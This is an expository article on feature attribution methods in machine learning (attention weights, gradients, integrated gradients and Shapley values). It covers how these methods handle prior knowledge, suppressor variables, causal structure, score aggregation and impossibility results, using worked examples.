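# Attention, gradient and Shapley explanations when much is already known about the input features

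## The three kinds of score and the knowledge they leave out

Feature attribution is a family of techniques in explainable machine learning, which tries to make the predictions of complex models understandable to people. A feature is a value that a model takes as input, such as a pixel, a word, a patient's age or the activity of a gene. An attribution score is a number that represents how much one feature contributed to one prediction. A bank can use these scores to see which entries in an application led a model to turn down a loan, and a hospital can do the same for a model that predicts sepsis. Most attribution methods are post-hoc, meaning that they explain a trained model without changing it.

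People who use attribution scores often know a lot about the features before they look at any model. A geneticist has databases of which genes work together, and a meteorologist knows that the season affects the temperature and not the other way round. Three of the most widely used kinds of score, which come from attention weights, gradients and Shapley values, are defined without using this knowledge.

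### Attention weights

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer holds its input as a sequence of positions, for example one per word, and updates the content of every position layer by layer. In an attention layer, the network computes three vectors from the current content of each position i: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. To update position i, it takes the dot product of qᵢ with the key of every position j and divides by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors. It then applies the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

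aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ( qᵢ · kⱼ / √d )

output at position i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

The shares aᵢⱼ are the attention weights. A weight of 0.3 means that 30% of the mixture at position i comes from position j. Vaswani and colleagues hoped that attention could make models more interpretable as a "side benefit", and they printed examples in which the weights seemed to follow sentence structure.

Attention weights are unreliable as attribution scores. They have no sign, so they cannot distinguish a word that raised the output from one that lowered it. A large weight on a value vector close to zero contributes little. There are also many sets of weights to choose from, since the encoder of the original transformer has six layers with eight attention heads each. A residual connection around each attention step also carries the old content forward unchanged. From the second layer on, position j no longer holds only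 word j, because earlier layers have mixed other words into it.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient of a model f for feature i is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ at the input x. It measures how fast the output changes as that feature alone changes. If the gradient is 3, raising the feature by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. In a linear model, the gradients are the coefficients. Practitioners have long multiplied coefficients by feature values to debug linear models, and the same product, gradient times input, is a common score for neural networks.

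Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, objected that the gradient can miss a feature's effect where the function has flattened out. Their example is f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the feature gets no credit, even though moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

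Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects gradients along the way. The user picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for "no information", such as an all-black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages each feature's gradient along that line, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

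In the flattening example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is 1/2. The feature changes by 2, so its score is 1/2 × 2 = 1, which equals the change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, in general, the scores of all features add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property they call completeness. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because integrating the gradient along the line gives the total change in the output between its two ends. Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calls.

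Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through the model f(x1, x2) = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients give each feature a score of 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), they give x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 1, because only x2 differs from the baseline. Both sets of scores sum to 1, as completeness requires for each baseline.

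### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. In attribution the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Imagine revealing the features of an instance one at a time, in some order, and noting how far the expected output moves at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average size of its own step, with its sign, over all possible orders. The usual formula groups the orders by coalition, a coalition S being the set of features held at their real values:

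φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The steps in any one order add up to the final output minus the starting point, usually the average prediction, so Shapley values are complete as well.

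Two complete methods can still disagree about the same prediction. For f = min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients assign the whole change to x1, because x1 is the smaller value all along the straight line from baseline to input. Shapley values assign 1/2 to each feature, because neither can raise the minimum alone. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

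The hard part of the formula is v(S). A trained model generally cannot run with half of its inputs missing, so something has to stand in for them. There are two main conventions:

- Marginal fill-in draws the missing values from reference data and ignores the features that are fixed: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]. Much of the literature calls this the interventional version.
- Conditional fill-in draws values that are likely given the fixed features: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

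Suppose a model prices flats from the floor number and the number of storeys in the building, and the flat in question is on floor 12. When the number of storeys is treated as missing, marginal fill-in draws a value from any building in the reference data, so the model eventually receives an impossible input, such as floor 12 of a three-storey building. Conditional fill-in draws only from buildings that have a twelfth floor, if the conditional distribution is estimated well. Sarpong and Commey note that the two conventions agree only when the features are independent.

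*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the family of methods and software that estimates Shapley values for model predictions. The paper defines SHAP values with conditional fill-in. Because conditional expectations are difficult to compute, Lundberg and Lee assumed for estimation that the features are independent, which makes the conditional version the same as the marginal one. If one also assumes that the model is linear, a single run with the missing features set to their averages is enough.

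Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose estimator from that paper, still uses marginal fill-in by default, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes it as routinely evaluating feature combinations that never arise in practice. Conditional fill-in also has a drawback, since errors in the estimated distribution pass into the scores. TreeSHAP, the variant for models built from decision trees, has two settings. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) explains that one replaces omitted features with values from a background sample, while the other follows the branches of each tree and weights them by the share of training data that went down them.

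### What goes into each score

With the definitions in place, it is easy to list what each method needs before it can return a number.

| Score | What the method takes as input | What the scores add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | model, instance | 1, for each position in each head |
| Gradient | model, instance | nothing in particular |
| Integrated gradients | model, instance, baseline | output minus output at the baseline |
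| Shapley value, marginal fill-in | model, instance, reference data | output minus average output |
| Shapley value, conditional fill-in | model, instance, distribution estimated from data | output minus average output |

No row has an entry for rules, causes, groups or expectations. If two analysts run the same method on the same model, instance and reference data, they get identical scores even if only one of them knows that a certain combination of values cannot occur, because the method does not take that fact as input. For the same reason, a score can contradict the fact even when the software has no bugs.

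Some knowledge can still enter these scores indirectly. An expert can pick a baseline that makes sense in the field, and conditional fill-in reflects whatever dependence between features appears in the data. But dependence alone doesn't show which feature affects which. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) presents four causal models of two features that produce exactly the same data distribution. In one, x1 causes x2; in another, x2 causes x1; in a third, a hidden factor causes both; and in the last, they affect each other. Marginal Shapley values are the same in all four cases, and so are conditional ones if they average over all feature orders in the standard way.

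A method that leaves out the user's knowledge still makes assumptions about the features. Sarpong and Commey conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method". A straight line from a black image to a photograph passes through a series of dimmed photographs, and marginal fill-in treats floor number and building height as unrelated. The user may know that these built-in assumptions are false.

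*Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (Beckh, Müller and colleagues, 2021) points out that attribution can detect that a feature and the output are associated but does not explain why the feature matters, so users have to supply the context themselves. A layperson may not have that context, and even an expert may struggle to supply it for raw sensor data such as audio signals.

### Four kinds of prior knowledge

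Beckh and colleagues classify prior knowledge by its source (science, general knowledge of the world or expert intuition) and its form, such as equations, rules, graphs or human feedback. For attribution, it is more useful to classify it by the kind of fact it contains about the features, because each kind conflicts with the scores in a different way.

Some knowledge rules out combinations of values, such as floor 12 in a three-storey house. A category such as a patient's blood group usually enters a model as several indicator columns, exactly one of which is 1, so a row with two 1s in those columns cannot describe a real patient. Physical laws also exclude combinations. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies SHAP to the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that serve as a standard toy model of chaotic weather. The system's state settles onto a thin, butterfly-shaped set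 of points. Filling in its variables independently will typically produce states off that set, which may make the scores misleading.

Knowledge of causal direction means knowing which feature affects which. In an example from Heskes and colleagues, the season affects the temperature, and the temperature affects how many people rent bikes. We know that the temperature doesn't affect the season, but we can't learn this from their correlation, which is the same in both directions.

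Features can also belong together in groups or networks. Biologists have catalogued which genes take part in which pathways (chains of molecular reactions that each do one job in the cell) and mapped how pathways influence each other. The columns for blood group also form a group. The meaningful question may therefore be about the whole pathway or the whole variable, but the standard methods return a separate number for every gene and every column.

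Finally, people have expectations about relevance. In a photograph of a dog, most people expect the pixels on the dog to matter most, and some evaluations build on this by measuring what share of the scores falls inside boxes drawn around objects. This kind of knowledge is the least firm because, unlike the knowledge that a combination of features is impossible, it can be wrong about the model. Sundararajan and colleagues point to a picture of a cabbage butterfly for which integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf underneath, which may really have contributed to the prediction. A model can even make good use of a suppressor variable, a feature unrelated to the target that cancels noise in another feature.

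### A model with two features

A very small model is enough to bring out the conflict. Let

f(x1, x2) = x2

and suppose it is known that x1 causes x2, and that x2 = 2·x1 always holds. This is a special case of a model that Heskes and colleagues analyse, in which the output is a multiple of x2 and x2 is on average a multiple of x1. Take the instance x1 = 3, x2 = 6, and reference data in which both features average 0.

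The gradient is 0 for x1 and 1 for x2 at every input, so integrated gradients give x1 zero from any baseline. From the baseline (0, 0), x2 gets the full 6.

The marginal Shapley value takes four evaluations of v. With nothing fixed, the average output is 0. With x1 fixed at 3 and x2 drawn from the reference data, it is still 0. With x2 fixed at 6, the output is 6 whatever value x1 takes, so it is also 6 with both fixed. Since x1 adds 0 whether it comes first or second, its Shapley value is 0, and x2 gets 6. The shortcut that Lundberg and Lee derive for linear models with independent features, coefficient times distance from the average, gives the same answer because the coefficient of x1 is 0. The model has no attention layer, so there are no attention weights to compare.

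One of the axioms listed by Sundararajan and colleagues is that a variable must score zero if the function does not depend on it, so x1's zero is right for the formula alone. But in the real system, raising x1 by one unit raises x2 by 2 and the prediction by 2. The marginal calculation also evaluated pairs such as (3, −4), which the rule x2 = 2·x1 forbids. These pairs did no harm here because f ignores x1, but they could with another function.

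The bike example has the same structure if the model predicts rentals from the temperature alone. Heskes and colleagues compare two days at 13 degrees Celsius, one in autumn and one in winter. Marginal Shapley values are the same for both predictions, although 13 degrees is cool for autumn and warm for winter. Methods that account for the causal link can give part of the credit to the season, or to x1 in the earlier example.

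### Applying the knowledge after scoring

Researchers who have prior knowledge about the features often compute standard scores first and then use what they know to sort, group or add them up. In *Knowledge Graphs and Explainable AI as Complementary Resources for Urban Mining*, Gronewald, Emrich and Mehdiyev (2026) formally describe this step, which they call "Lifting". It matches each scored feature to an item in a database of known things and then sums the scores from parts to wholes. In their example, an image model classifies a door as a fire door, and lifting identifies three highlighted regions as the door's seal, leaf and hardware. The gain is in vocabulary, since a building auditor can copy these terms into a report.

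AttentioFuse, a model for staging lung cancer that Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Black Box to Biological Insight*, present, applies the same idea to genes. It predicts how far a tumour has advanced from gene activity, copy-number changes and mutations, in two cohorts of 505 and 482 patients. Connections inside the network follow Reactome, a public database of pathways. To explain a prediction, Huang and colleagues first compute a score φ for every gene with Deep SHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks. They then add up the gene scores in each pathway p:

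S_p = Σ_g A_gp · φ_g

where A_gp is 1 if gene g belongs to pathway p and 0 otherwise. The last step combines the three data types, weighting each by its share of attention in the model, and averages over patients. For tumour size and extent in squamous-cell lung cancer, the top pathway categories were hemostasis with 22.3% of the total, signal transduction with 17.9% and the cell cycle with 16.3%.

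*Pathformer* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) builds 1,497 known pathways, and a map of how they influence each other, into a transformer for cancer data. But it explains the model with standard tools, ranking pathways and genes by ordinary SHAP values and data types by averaged attention weights. It then uses the pathways' SHAP values to score sub-networks of the map. Both systems use prior knowledge to build the model and to group the scores, but not in the scoring step itself.

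That gap matters because summing scores adds no information to them. Deep SHAP builds on an older method, DeepLIFT, which according to Lundberg and Lee approximates SHAP values by assuming that the input features are independent and the network is linear. Genes in the same pathway tend to rise and fall together, so the independence assumption fails within the groups being summed. Credit given to the wrong gene in the right pathway doesn't change the pathway's total, but credit given to a gene in the wrong pathway makes both pathways' totals wrong. In the two-feature model, a group containing both x1 and x2 correctly scores 6. If they are in separate groups, x1's group scores 0, however well established it is that x1 drives everything.

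Correct feature scores can also add up to an incorrect group score. Suppose a model multiplies three features, all equal to 1, and missing values are replaced with 0. The output is 0 unless all three features are present, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/3. If two of them form a group, adding their scores gives the group 2/3 and leaves 1/3 for the remaining feature, simply because the group has more members. But the output is 0 if either the group or the remaining feature is missing, so a Shapley calculation with these two as the players gives 1/2 to each.

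Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, prove that adding up the Shapley values of a group's features gives the same result as treating the group as a single player if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are independent of each other. They show in simulations that the results generally differ otherwise. Pathways that influence each other do not meet these conditions. The same problem affects the indicator columns of a category such as blood group. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls it "a common misconception" that adding up the columns' Shapley values recovers the Shapley value of the original variable. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) proves that treating the columns as a single player from the start does recover it.

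A gene that pushes the prediction towards advanced cancer has a positive score, and a gene that pushes against it has a negative one, so scores can cancel when they are summed over a pathway. A pathway with two genes at +0.5 and −0.5 sums to 0 and ranks below a pathway whose only active gene scores +0.1. The 0 is correct as a net effect, but readers use such rankings to see which pathways the model relies on, and for that purpose it is badly misleading. When Huang and colleagues rank single genes, they average absolute scores so that both directions count as evidence. A patient's pathway score, however, is a signed sum, and taking its absolute value cannot recover what cancelled. Summing absolute gene scores would avoid the cancellation, but it would favour pathways with many genes and give up completeness.

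AttentioFuse's pathway scores lose completeness anyway, because a gene that belongs to several pathways counts in full in each of them. The attention weighting distorts the scores further. The gene scores already measure contributions to the model's final output, including the effect of attention, so multiplying them by attention shares counts that effect twice. Huang and colleagues measure how well the pathway rankings agree across five rounds of training. This is a sensible check against noise, but it doesn't protect against errors from the scoring rule or the summation, because those recur in every round.

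## Whether a score describes the model or the world

In the model f(x1, x2) = x2, a score of zero for x1 correctly describes the formula but not the system that produced the data. A model can also depend heavily on a feature unrelated to the target. A high score for that feature is then correct for the model, but it would be wrong to conclude that the feature is related to the target in the world.

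### A feature that only cancels noise

Suppose a target z is 1 for patients with a disease and −1 for patients without it, and both groups are equally large. A blood test returns x1 = z + noise. A second sensor picks up the noise alone, so x2 = noise, and the noise is independent of z. The best model is

f(x1, x2) = x1 − x2 = z

If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the sign of x1 alone matches z for about 69% of patients, while x1 − x2 matches it for all of them. x2 is a suppressor variable, which on its own predicts z no better than a coin toss.

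A patient with z = 1 and noise = 2 has x1 = 3 and x2 = 2. The gradient is 1 for x1 and −1 for x2, so gradient times input gives 3 and −2. Integrated gradients from the baseline (0, 0) give the same two numbers. So do marginal Shapley values, because both features average 0. Patients with x2 = 2 are just as likely to be ill as patients with x2 = −2, so a doctor would be wrong to read the score of −2 for x2 as evidence against the disease.

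Suppressors arise easily in medicine. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a physiological marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, for a disease that is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the sex-specific level from the marker. Sex therefore gets a nonzero score, and a clinician may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

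### Which methods credit the suppressor

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses a more general version of the example, in which the noise in the two features is correlated rather than identical. It proves that the suppressor gets a non-zero score from gradients, integrated gradients, LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the outputs around one instance) and permutation importance (which shuffles one feature's values and measures how much the error grows). Counterfactual explanations, the smallest changes to an input that flip the decision, also change the suppressor.

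In a linear model, a feature's integrated gradients score is its weight times its distance from the baseline, so a feature with a non-zero weight scores zero only if it is at its baseline value. Looking only at the top-ranked features doesn't reliably exclude the suppressor, since its weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

The result for Shapley values depends on the fill-in. With marginal fill-in, x2 moves the expected output by −2 whether it comes first or second. With conditional fill-in, the expected outputs are:

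- 0 with nothing known;
- 0 with only x2 known, because the output equals z and x2 carries no information about z;
- 0.64 with only x1 = 3 known, which is the average of z among patients with this test result;
- 1 with both known.

x2 adds 0 when it comes first and 0.36 when it comes after x1, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.18, and the sign has changed.

Some methods do return zero, including Pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example the output is z, and the noise does not vary with z.

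| Score for the patient with x1 = 3, x2 = 2 | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | −2 |
| Shapley value, marginal fill-in | 3 | −2 |
| Shapley value, conditional fill-in | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Covariance with the output (same for every patient) | 1 | 0 |

The benchmark by Wilming and colleagues measures how much this matters with more features. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 × 8 pixels. A class signal filled the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class filled the upper-left and upper-right corners. They trained linear classifiers on these images and checked how reliably each method ranked class-related pixels above the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the signal was strong enough for near-perfect classification, LIME and permutation importance scored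 around 0.6. SHAP, in a setting that accounts for correlations, did moderately well, and Pattern came close to 1. Permutation importance ranked the distractor-only corner well above the signal-only corner.

The benchmark counts a pixel as important only if it is related to the class. It therefore penalises a method for correctly showing that a classifier puts a large weight on a suppressor. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did best on single images, but their maps for one image closely matched their average maps and barely resembled the image itself, so the maps mostly reflected the statistics of the training data.

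### The case for crediting it anyway

One reply is that the model does use x2. If the second sensor breaks and returns 10 instead of 2, the output for our patient drops from 1 to −7 and the prediction flips. An engineer who had seen a score of zero would have no reason to check that sensor. On this view, the scores of 3 and −2 are correct, and the doctor is wrong to read them as facts about the disease.

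In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish ground truth about the process that generated the data from ground truth about the model's behaviour. They test explanations against the model's behaviour, "even if the model relies on spurious or undesirable correlations".

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, question whether "using a feature" has such a clear meaning. Since x1 − x2 equals z, the model's output is statistically independent of x2. If the noise rises, x1 and x2 rise by the same amount and the output does not change. A change in x2 affects the output only when x1 does not change with it, as with the broken sensor.

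A hiring model with a non-zero weight on sex may favour one sex. Alternatively, another feature may contain a sex difference unrelated to job performance, and the model may use the weight to subtract that difference, which makes the output less dependent on sex. An auditor cannot tell these cases apart from the weight alone and also needs to know how the data came about.

Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement called the statistical association property, which allows a feature a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. They consider this necessary for checking models, scientific discovery and choosing interventions. It seems too strong for checking models, because a score of zero for x2 would hide the model's exposure to the broken sensor. They grant that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know which inputs the model uses.

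The requirement also fails when features matter only in combination. Let the target be 1 if exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Neither coin alone is associated with the target, but together they determine it. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that measuring one feature at a time misses such interactions, and look for a score that accounts for several features at once without crediting suppressors.

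### True to the model or true to the data

Much of this dispute has played out as an argument about how to fill in missing features for Shapley values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal fill-in with an argument about causes. They separate the true features of, say, a loan applicant from the values that someone enters into the algorithm. Whatever causes what in the applicant's life, the entered values cause the output. To measure the effect of some inputs, one should therefore set them by hand and leave the others at their usual distribution:

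E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The notation do(…) means that someone sets the variables from outside instead of observing that they have these values. The right-hand side is marginal fill-in, which requires only the causal knowledge that inputs cause outputs.

One counterexample to conditional fill-in is the function f(x1, x2) = x1, where x1 and x2 are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the output exceeds its average by 1/2. Marginal Shapley values assign all of this difference to x1. Conditional Shapley values assign 1/4 to each feature because knowing x2 reveals x1, so x2 gets half the credit even though the function doesn't use it.

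In 2019, Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland treated marginal fill-in as a poor approximation when features are dependent. They sought to estimate the conditional distribution instead, for instance by fitting a multivariate normal distribution to the data. Janzing and colleagues cite this work as an example of a flawed "improvement" to SHAP. The main argument for Aas and colleagues' approach is that marginal fill-in can create impossible inputs, on which the model's output may be meaningless.

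Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each side is right for a different purpose. They call marginal Shapley values "true to the model" and conditional ones "true to the data". They compare the two on a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 people. The model does not use body mass index, so the marginal Shapley value for that feature is zero. Its conditional value is not zero, because body mass index is correlated with features that the model does use. An auditor could use conditional values to notice that a model depends on a sensitive feature through its proxies, although Chen and colleagues say that a plain correlation analysis can also find proxies.

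Chen and colleagues then ran one experiment for each purpose. The first concerns loan applicants who want to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on data from the lending platform LendingClub to predict defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the average. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

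This result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly how much the output changes when one sets that feature to its average. The experiment confirms that marginal values measure how the output changes when only one entry changes, but real applicants can seldom change one entry alone. A change that lowers the predicted risk also may not lower the actual risk. Haufe and colleagues warn that changing a suppressor, or a symptom of the target, can change the model's output without changing the target.

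Chen and colleagues studied the other purpose, learning about a domain, using measured activity levels of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 true genes than ranking by marginal ones, because the conditional values spread credit to correlated genes that the Lasso had dropped. But they got a similar benefit with marginal values by switching to an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads weight across correlated genes. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas calculating the conditional values took six hours. A researcher who wants to learn about the genes may therefore do better by changing the model instead of the score.

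Conditional values are also less true to the world than the label suggests. In an example by Martin and Haufe, a doctor measures blood glucose G to detect diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast:

G = 85 + 0.4 · C + 40 · Y + noise

C is the amount of carbohydrate, Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. If a patient ate nothing, a healthy reading would be around 85, so a reading of 125 makes diabetes very likely. If C was 100, a healthy reading would be around 125, so the same reading makes diabetes very unlikely. Because carbohydrates explain away the high reading, their conditional Shapley values tend to be negative for large breakfasts. Martin and Haufe compute these values from the true probabilities of diabetes, so the negative values are not caused by errors in a trained model. A reader could easily misinterpret them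 as showing that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

We can dismiss this conclusion only because we know that breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose and that this breakfast does not affect diabetes. Another feature with the same pattern of scores might really lower the risk. The right fill-in for a domain question can also depend on causes. For example, the causal Shapley values proposed by Heskes and colleagues equal the marginal values if a hidden factor affects both features, and the conditional values if the features affect each other.

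Marginal Shapley values and gradients are the more natural choice for auditing a model, because they are zero for any input the model's function does not use. Learning about the domain also requires causal knowledge, whether the Shapley values are marginal or conditional.

### When an explanation has to agree with what people believe

One way to keep doctors from misreading x2 would be to require a score of zero for any feature they know to be unrelated to the disease. The main objection is that an explanation forced to agree with prior knowledge cannot show that the model violates it.

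Add a third feature to the example, a mark m that one hospital prints on its scans. That hospital treats the most severe cases, and the model has learned to exploit this:

g(x1, x2, m) = x1 − x2 + 5m

For a patient with x1 = 3, x2 = 2 and m = 1, the output is 6. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients give scores of 3, −2 and 5, and the 5 reveals the model's flawed reliance on the printed mark. Suppose an analyst fixes the score of m at zero, correctly reasoning that the mark has nothing to do with disease. If the scores must still add up to 6, the missing 5 has to be divided between x1 and x2. Splitting it evenly gives scores of 5.5, 0.5 and 0. The explanation now looks medically sensible, but it wrongly attributes much of the mark's effect to the blood test.

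*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, an explanation that does not depend on the model at all. The paper calls such explanations trivial, because every model that makes the same prediction gets the same explanation and the user learns nothing about which of them is in use. One of its examples, an algorithm that estimates the causal dependencies around an instance and returns a variable, may still give a result that is true of the world.

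Experts' beliefs about the features can also be wrong. Haufe and colleagues point out that a model may use a real pattern that no expert knows about yet, leading an expert to reject a correct explanation. Wilming and colleagues worry that a pathologist may look for familiar structures in a heat map and ignore unfamiliar ones. If developers then adjust the explanations to please the pathologist, the developers and the pathologist reinforce each other's mistakes.

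The objection is much weaker against methods that use knowledge about the inputs but don't constrain the scores directly. A rule about which combinations of values can occur limits the inputs on which a method evaluates the model, but the model still produces the outputs. If the hospital mark varies between otherwise similar real scans, a method that considers only possible inputs can still detect the mark's effect on the model's output.

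The broken sensor produced the input x1 = 3, x2 = 10, which is impossible because it would require z = −7. A method that skips impossible inputs would therefore miss the failure. An auditor who cares about faulty or manipulated inputs needs to see what the model does with them.

A sensible compromise is to compute unconstrained scores as well and look for disagreements with prior knowledge. A disagreement doesn't prove that the model is flawed, because suppressors can cause one too. The noise sensor's score of −2 and the hospital mark's score of 5 look equally suspicious, but only the dependence on the mark is a flaw.

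### Why some scores can do no better than guessing

Comparing unconstrained scores with prior knowledge works only if the scores reveal how the model behaves. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that many scores cannot be relied on for this. The theorem covers methods that are complete, as defined earlier, and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

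The user in their set-up wants to choose between two hypotheses about the model near an instance x, for example that the output rises with feature j or that it falls. The user sees only the scores and may apply any rule to them, including a random one. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case over all models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem is

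specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin instead of reading the scores achieves 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. So no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that feature j can vary continuously around its value in x and the baseline puts some weight on values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. A baseline of a black image or the average of the training data usually does. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that follow any given behaviour inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are rich enough for questions such as whether the output rises or falls. Linear models are not, and for them the scores do identify the behaviour.

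One feature is enough to see why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be 0 and the instance x = 1. Completeness then fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), whatever the method. Compare three models:

- Model A is f(t) = t. Its score is 1, and its output rises around t = 1.
- Model B starts at 0, climbs to 1.5 at t = 0.5 and then falls with slope −1, so that f(1) = 1. Its score is also 1, but its output falls around t = 1.
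- Model C is identical to A from t = 0.5 upwards but starts at f(0) = 4. Its score is −3, although it behaves exactly like A around t = 1.

The general proof works the same way for any behaviour and any baseline. It keeps the function fixed near the instance and changes it elsewhere until the average output at the baseline produces the desired score. Extra features don't prevent this, because the class contains models that ignore them.

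A score of 1 for model B correctly compares the output at x with the output at the baseline. But a positive score does not necessarily mean that raising the feature raises the output, although people often interpret such scores this way when they advise loan applicants or look for features that a model ignores.

Gradients are neither complete nor dependent on a baseline, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that they can be used to tell how the model's output responds to a small enough change in a feature. For larger changes, gradients can fail too.

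The theorem is about worst cases, but Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained models, using ten neural networks for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the actual change in output with the change expected from the scores. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all tests. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular data. On images, every method was near chance. Questions about such small changes are local, which favours local methods, but users commonly ask them.

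Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend deciding on the exact question and then querying the model until the answer is clear. For example, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to catch, with no false alarms, over 90% of cases where a 5% change in any of ten pixels can move the output by more than 1%. This calculation assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change, and the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together.

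Conditional Shapley values fall outside the theorem when features are dependent, because they are not linear in the sense it requires. Janzing and colleagues show this with an example in which a feature that the function ignores gets 1/4 instead of 0. With a single feature, however, there is nothing to condition on, so the two fill-ins are the same and models A and B again get the same score.

### What one must assume about the model

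Models A and B are indistinguishable only as long as both are possible. Suppose we know that the output either never falls or never rises as the feature increases. This rules out B and C, whose outputs both rise and fall. We can now reliably tell the direction from the sign of the score, which was useless for this question without that fact about the model.

Günther and colleagues turn this idea into a general test. They write F for the class of functions that the model might be, given everything the user already knows about it. The user first sees the prediction at x, which leaves the functions in F that make the same prediction. Then the user sees the explanation, which leaves only those that would also get the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining class is strictly simpler, as measured by its Rademacher complexity:

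R_n(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Each of n randomly drawn points gets a label σᵢ of 1 or −1 by coin toss, and the complexity is how well, on average, the best-fitting function in the class matches these labels. If the class can still fit random labels just as well after the explanation, the explanation has not narrowed down the model's behaviour at other points.

| Explanation | Class where it is not informative | Class where it is informative |
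|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions | functions whose gradients are bounded and change slowly |
| Gradient | polynomials of any degree | polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP, marginal fill-in | decision trees of any depth | decision trees up to a fixed depth, if n is large enough |

The negative result for gradients holds because one can change a differentiable function in a tiny region around x to produce any gradient at x without changing its values at the n points. The negative result for trees is more surprising because SHAP uses much more of the input space. Marginal Shapley values at x depend only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one feature value with x. A tree of unlimited depth can fit the n random points with leaves so small that they contain no point sharing a feature value with x.

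The problem is worse when features depend on each other. If two features are always equal, all the data lie on a diagonal line, and Günther and colleagues construct a class of simple step functions for which SHAP is not informative. One can set the scores to any achievable value by changing the model's output at points off the diagonal, where no real input falls.

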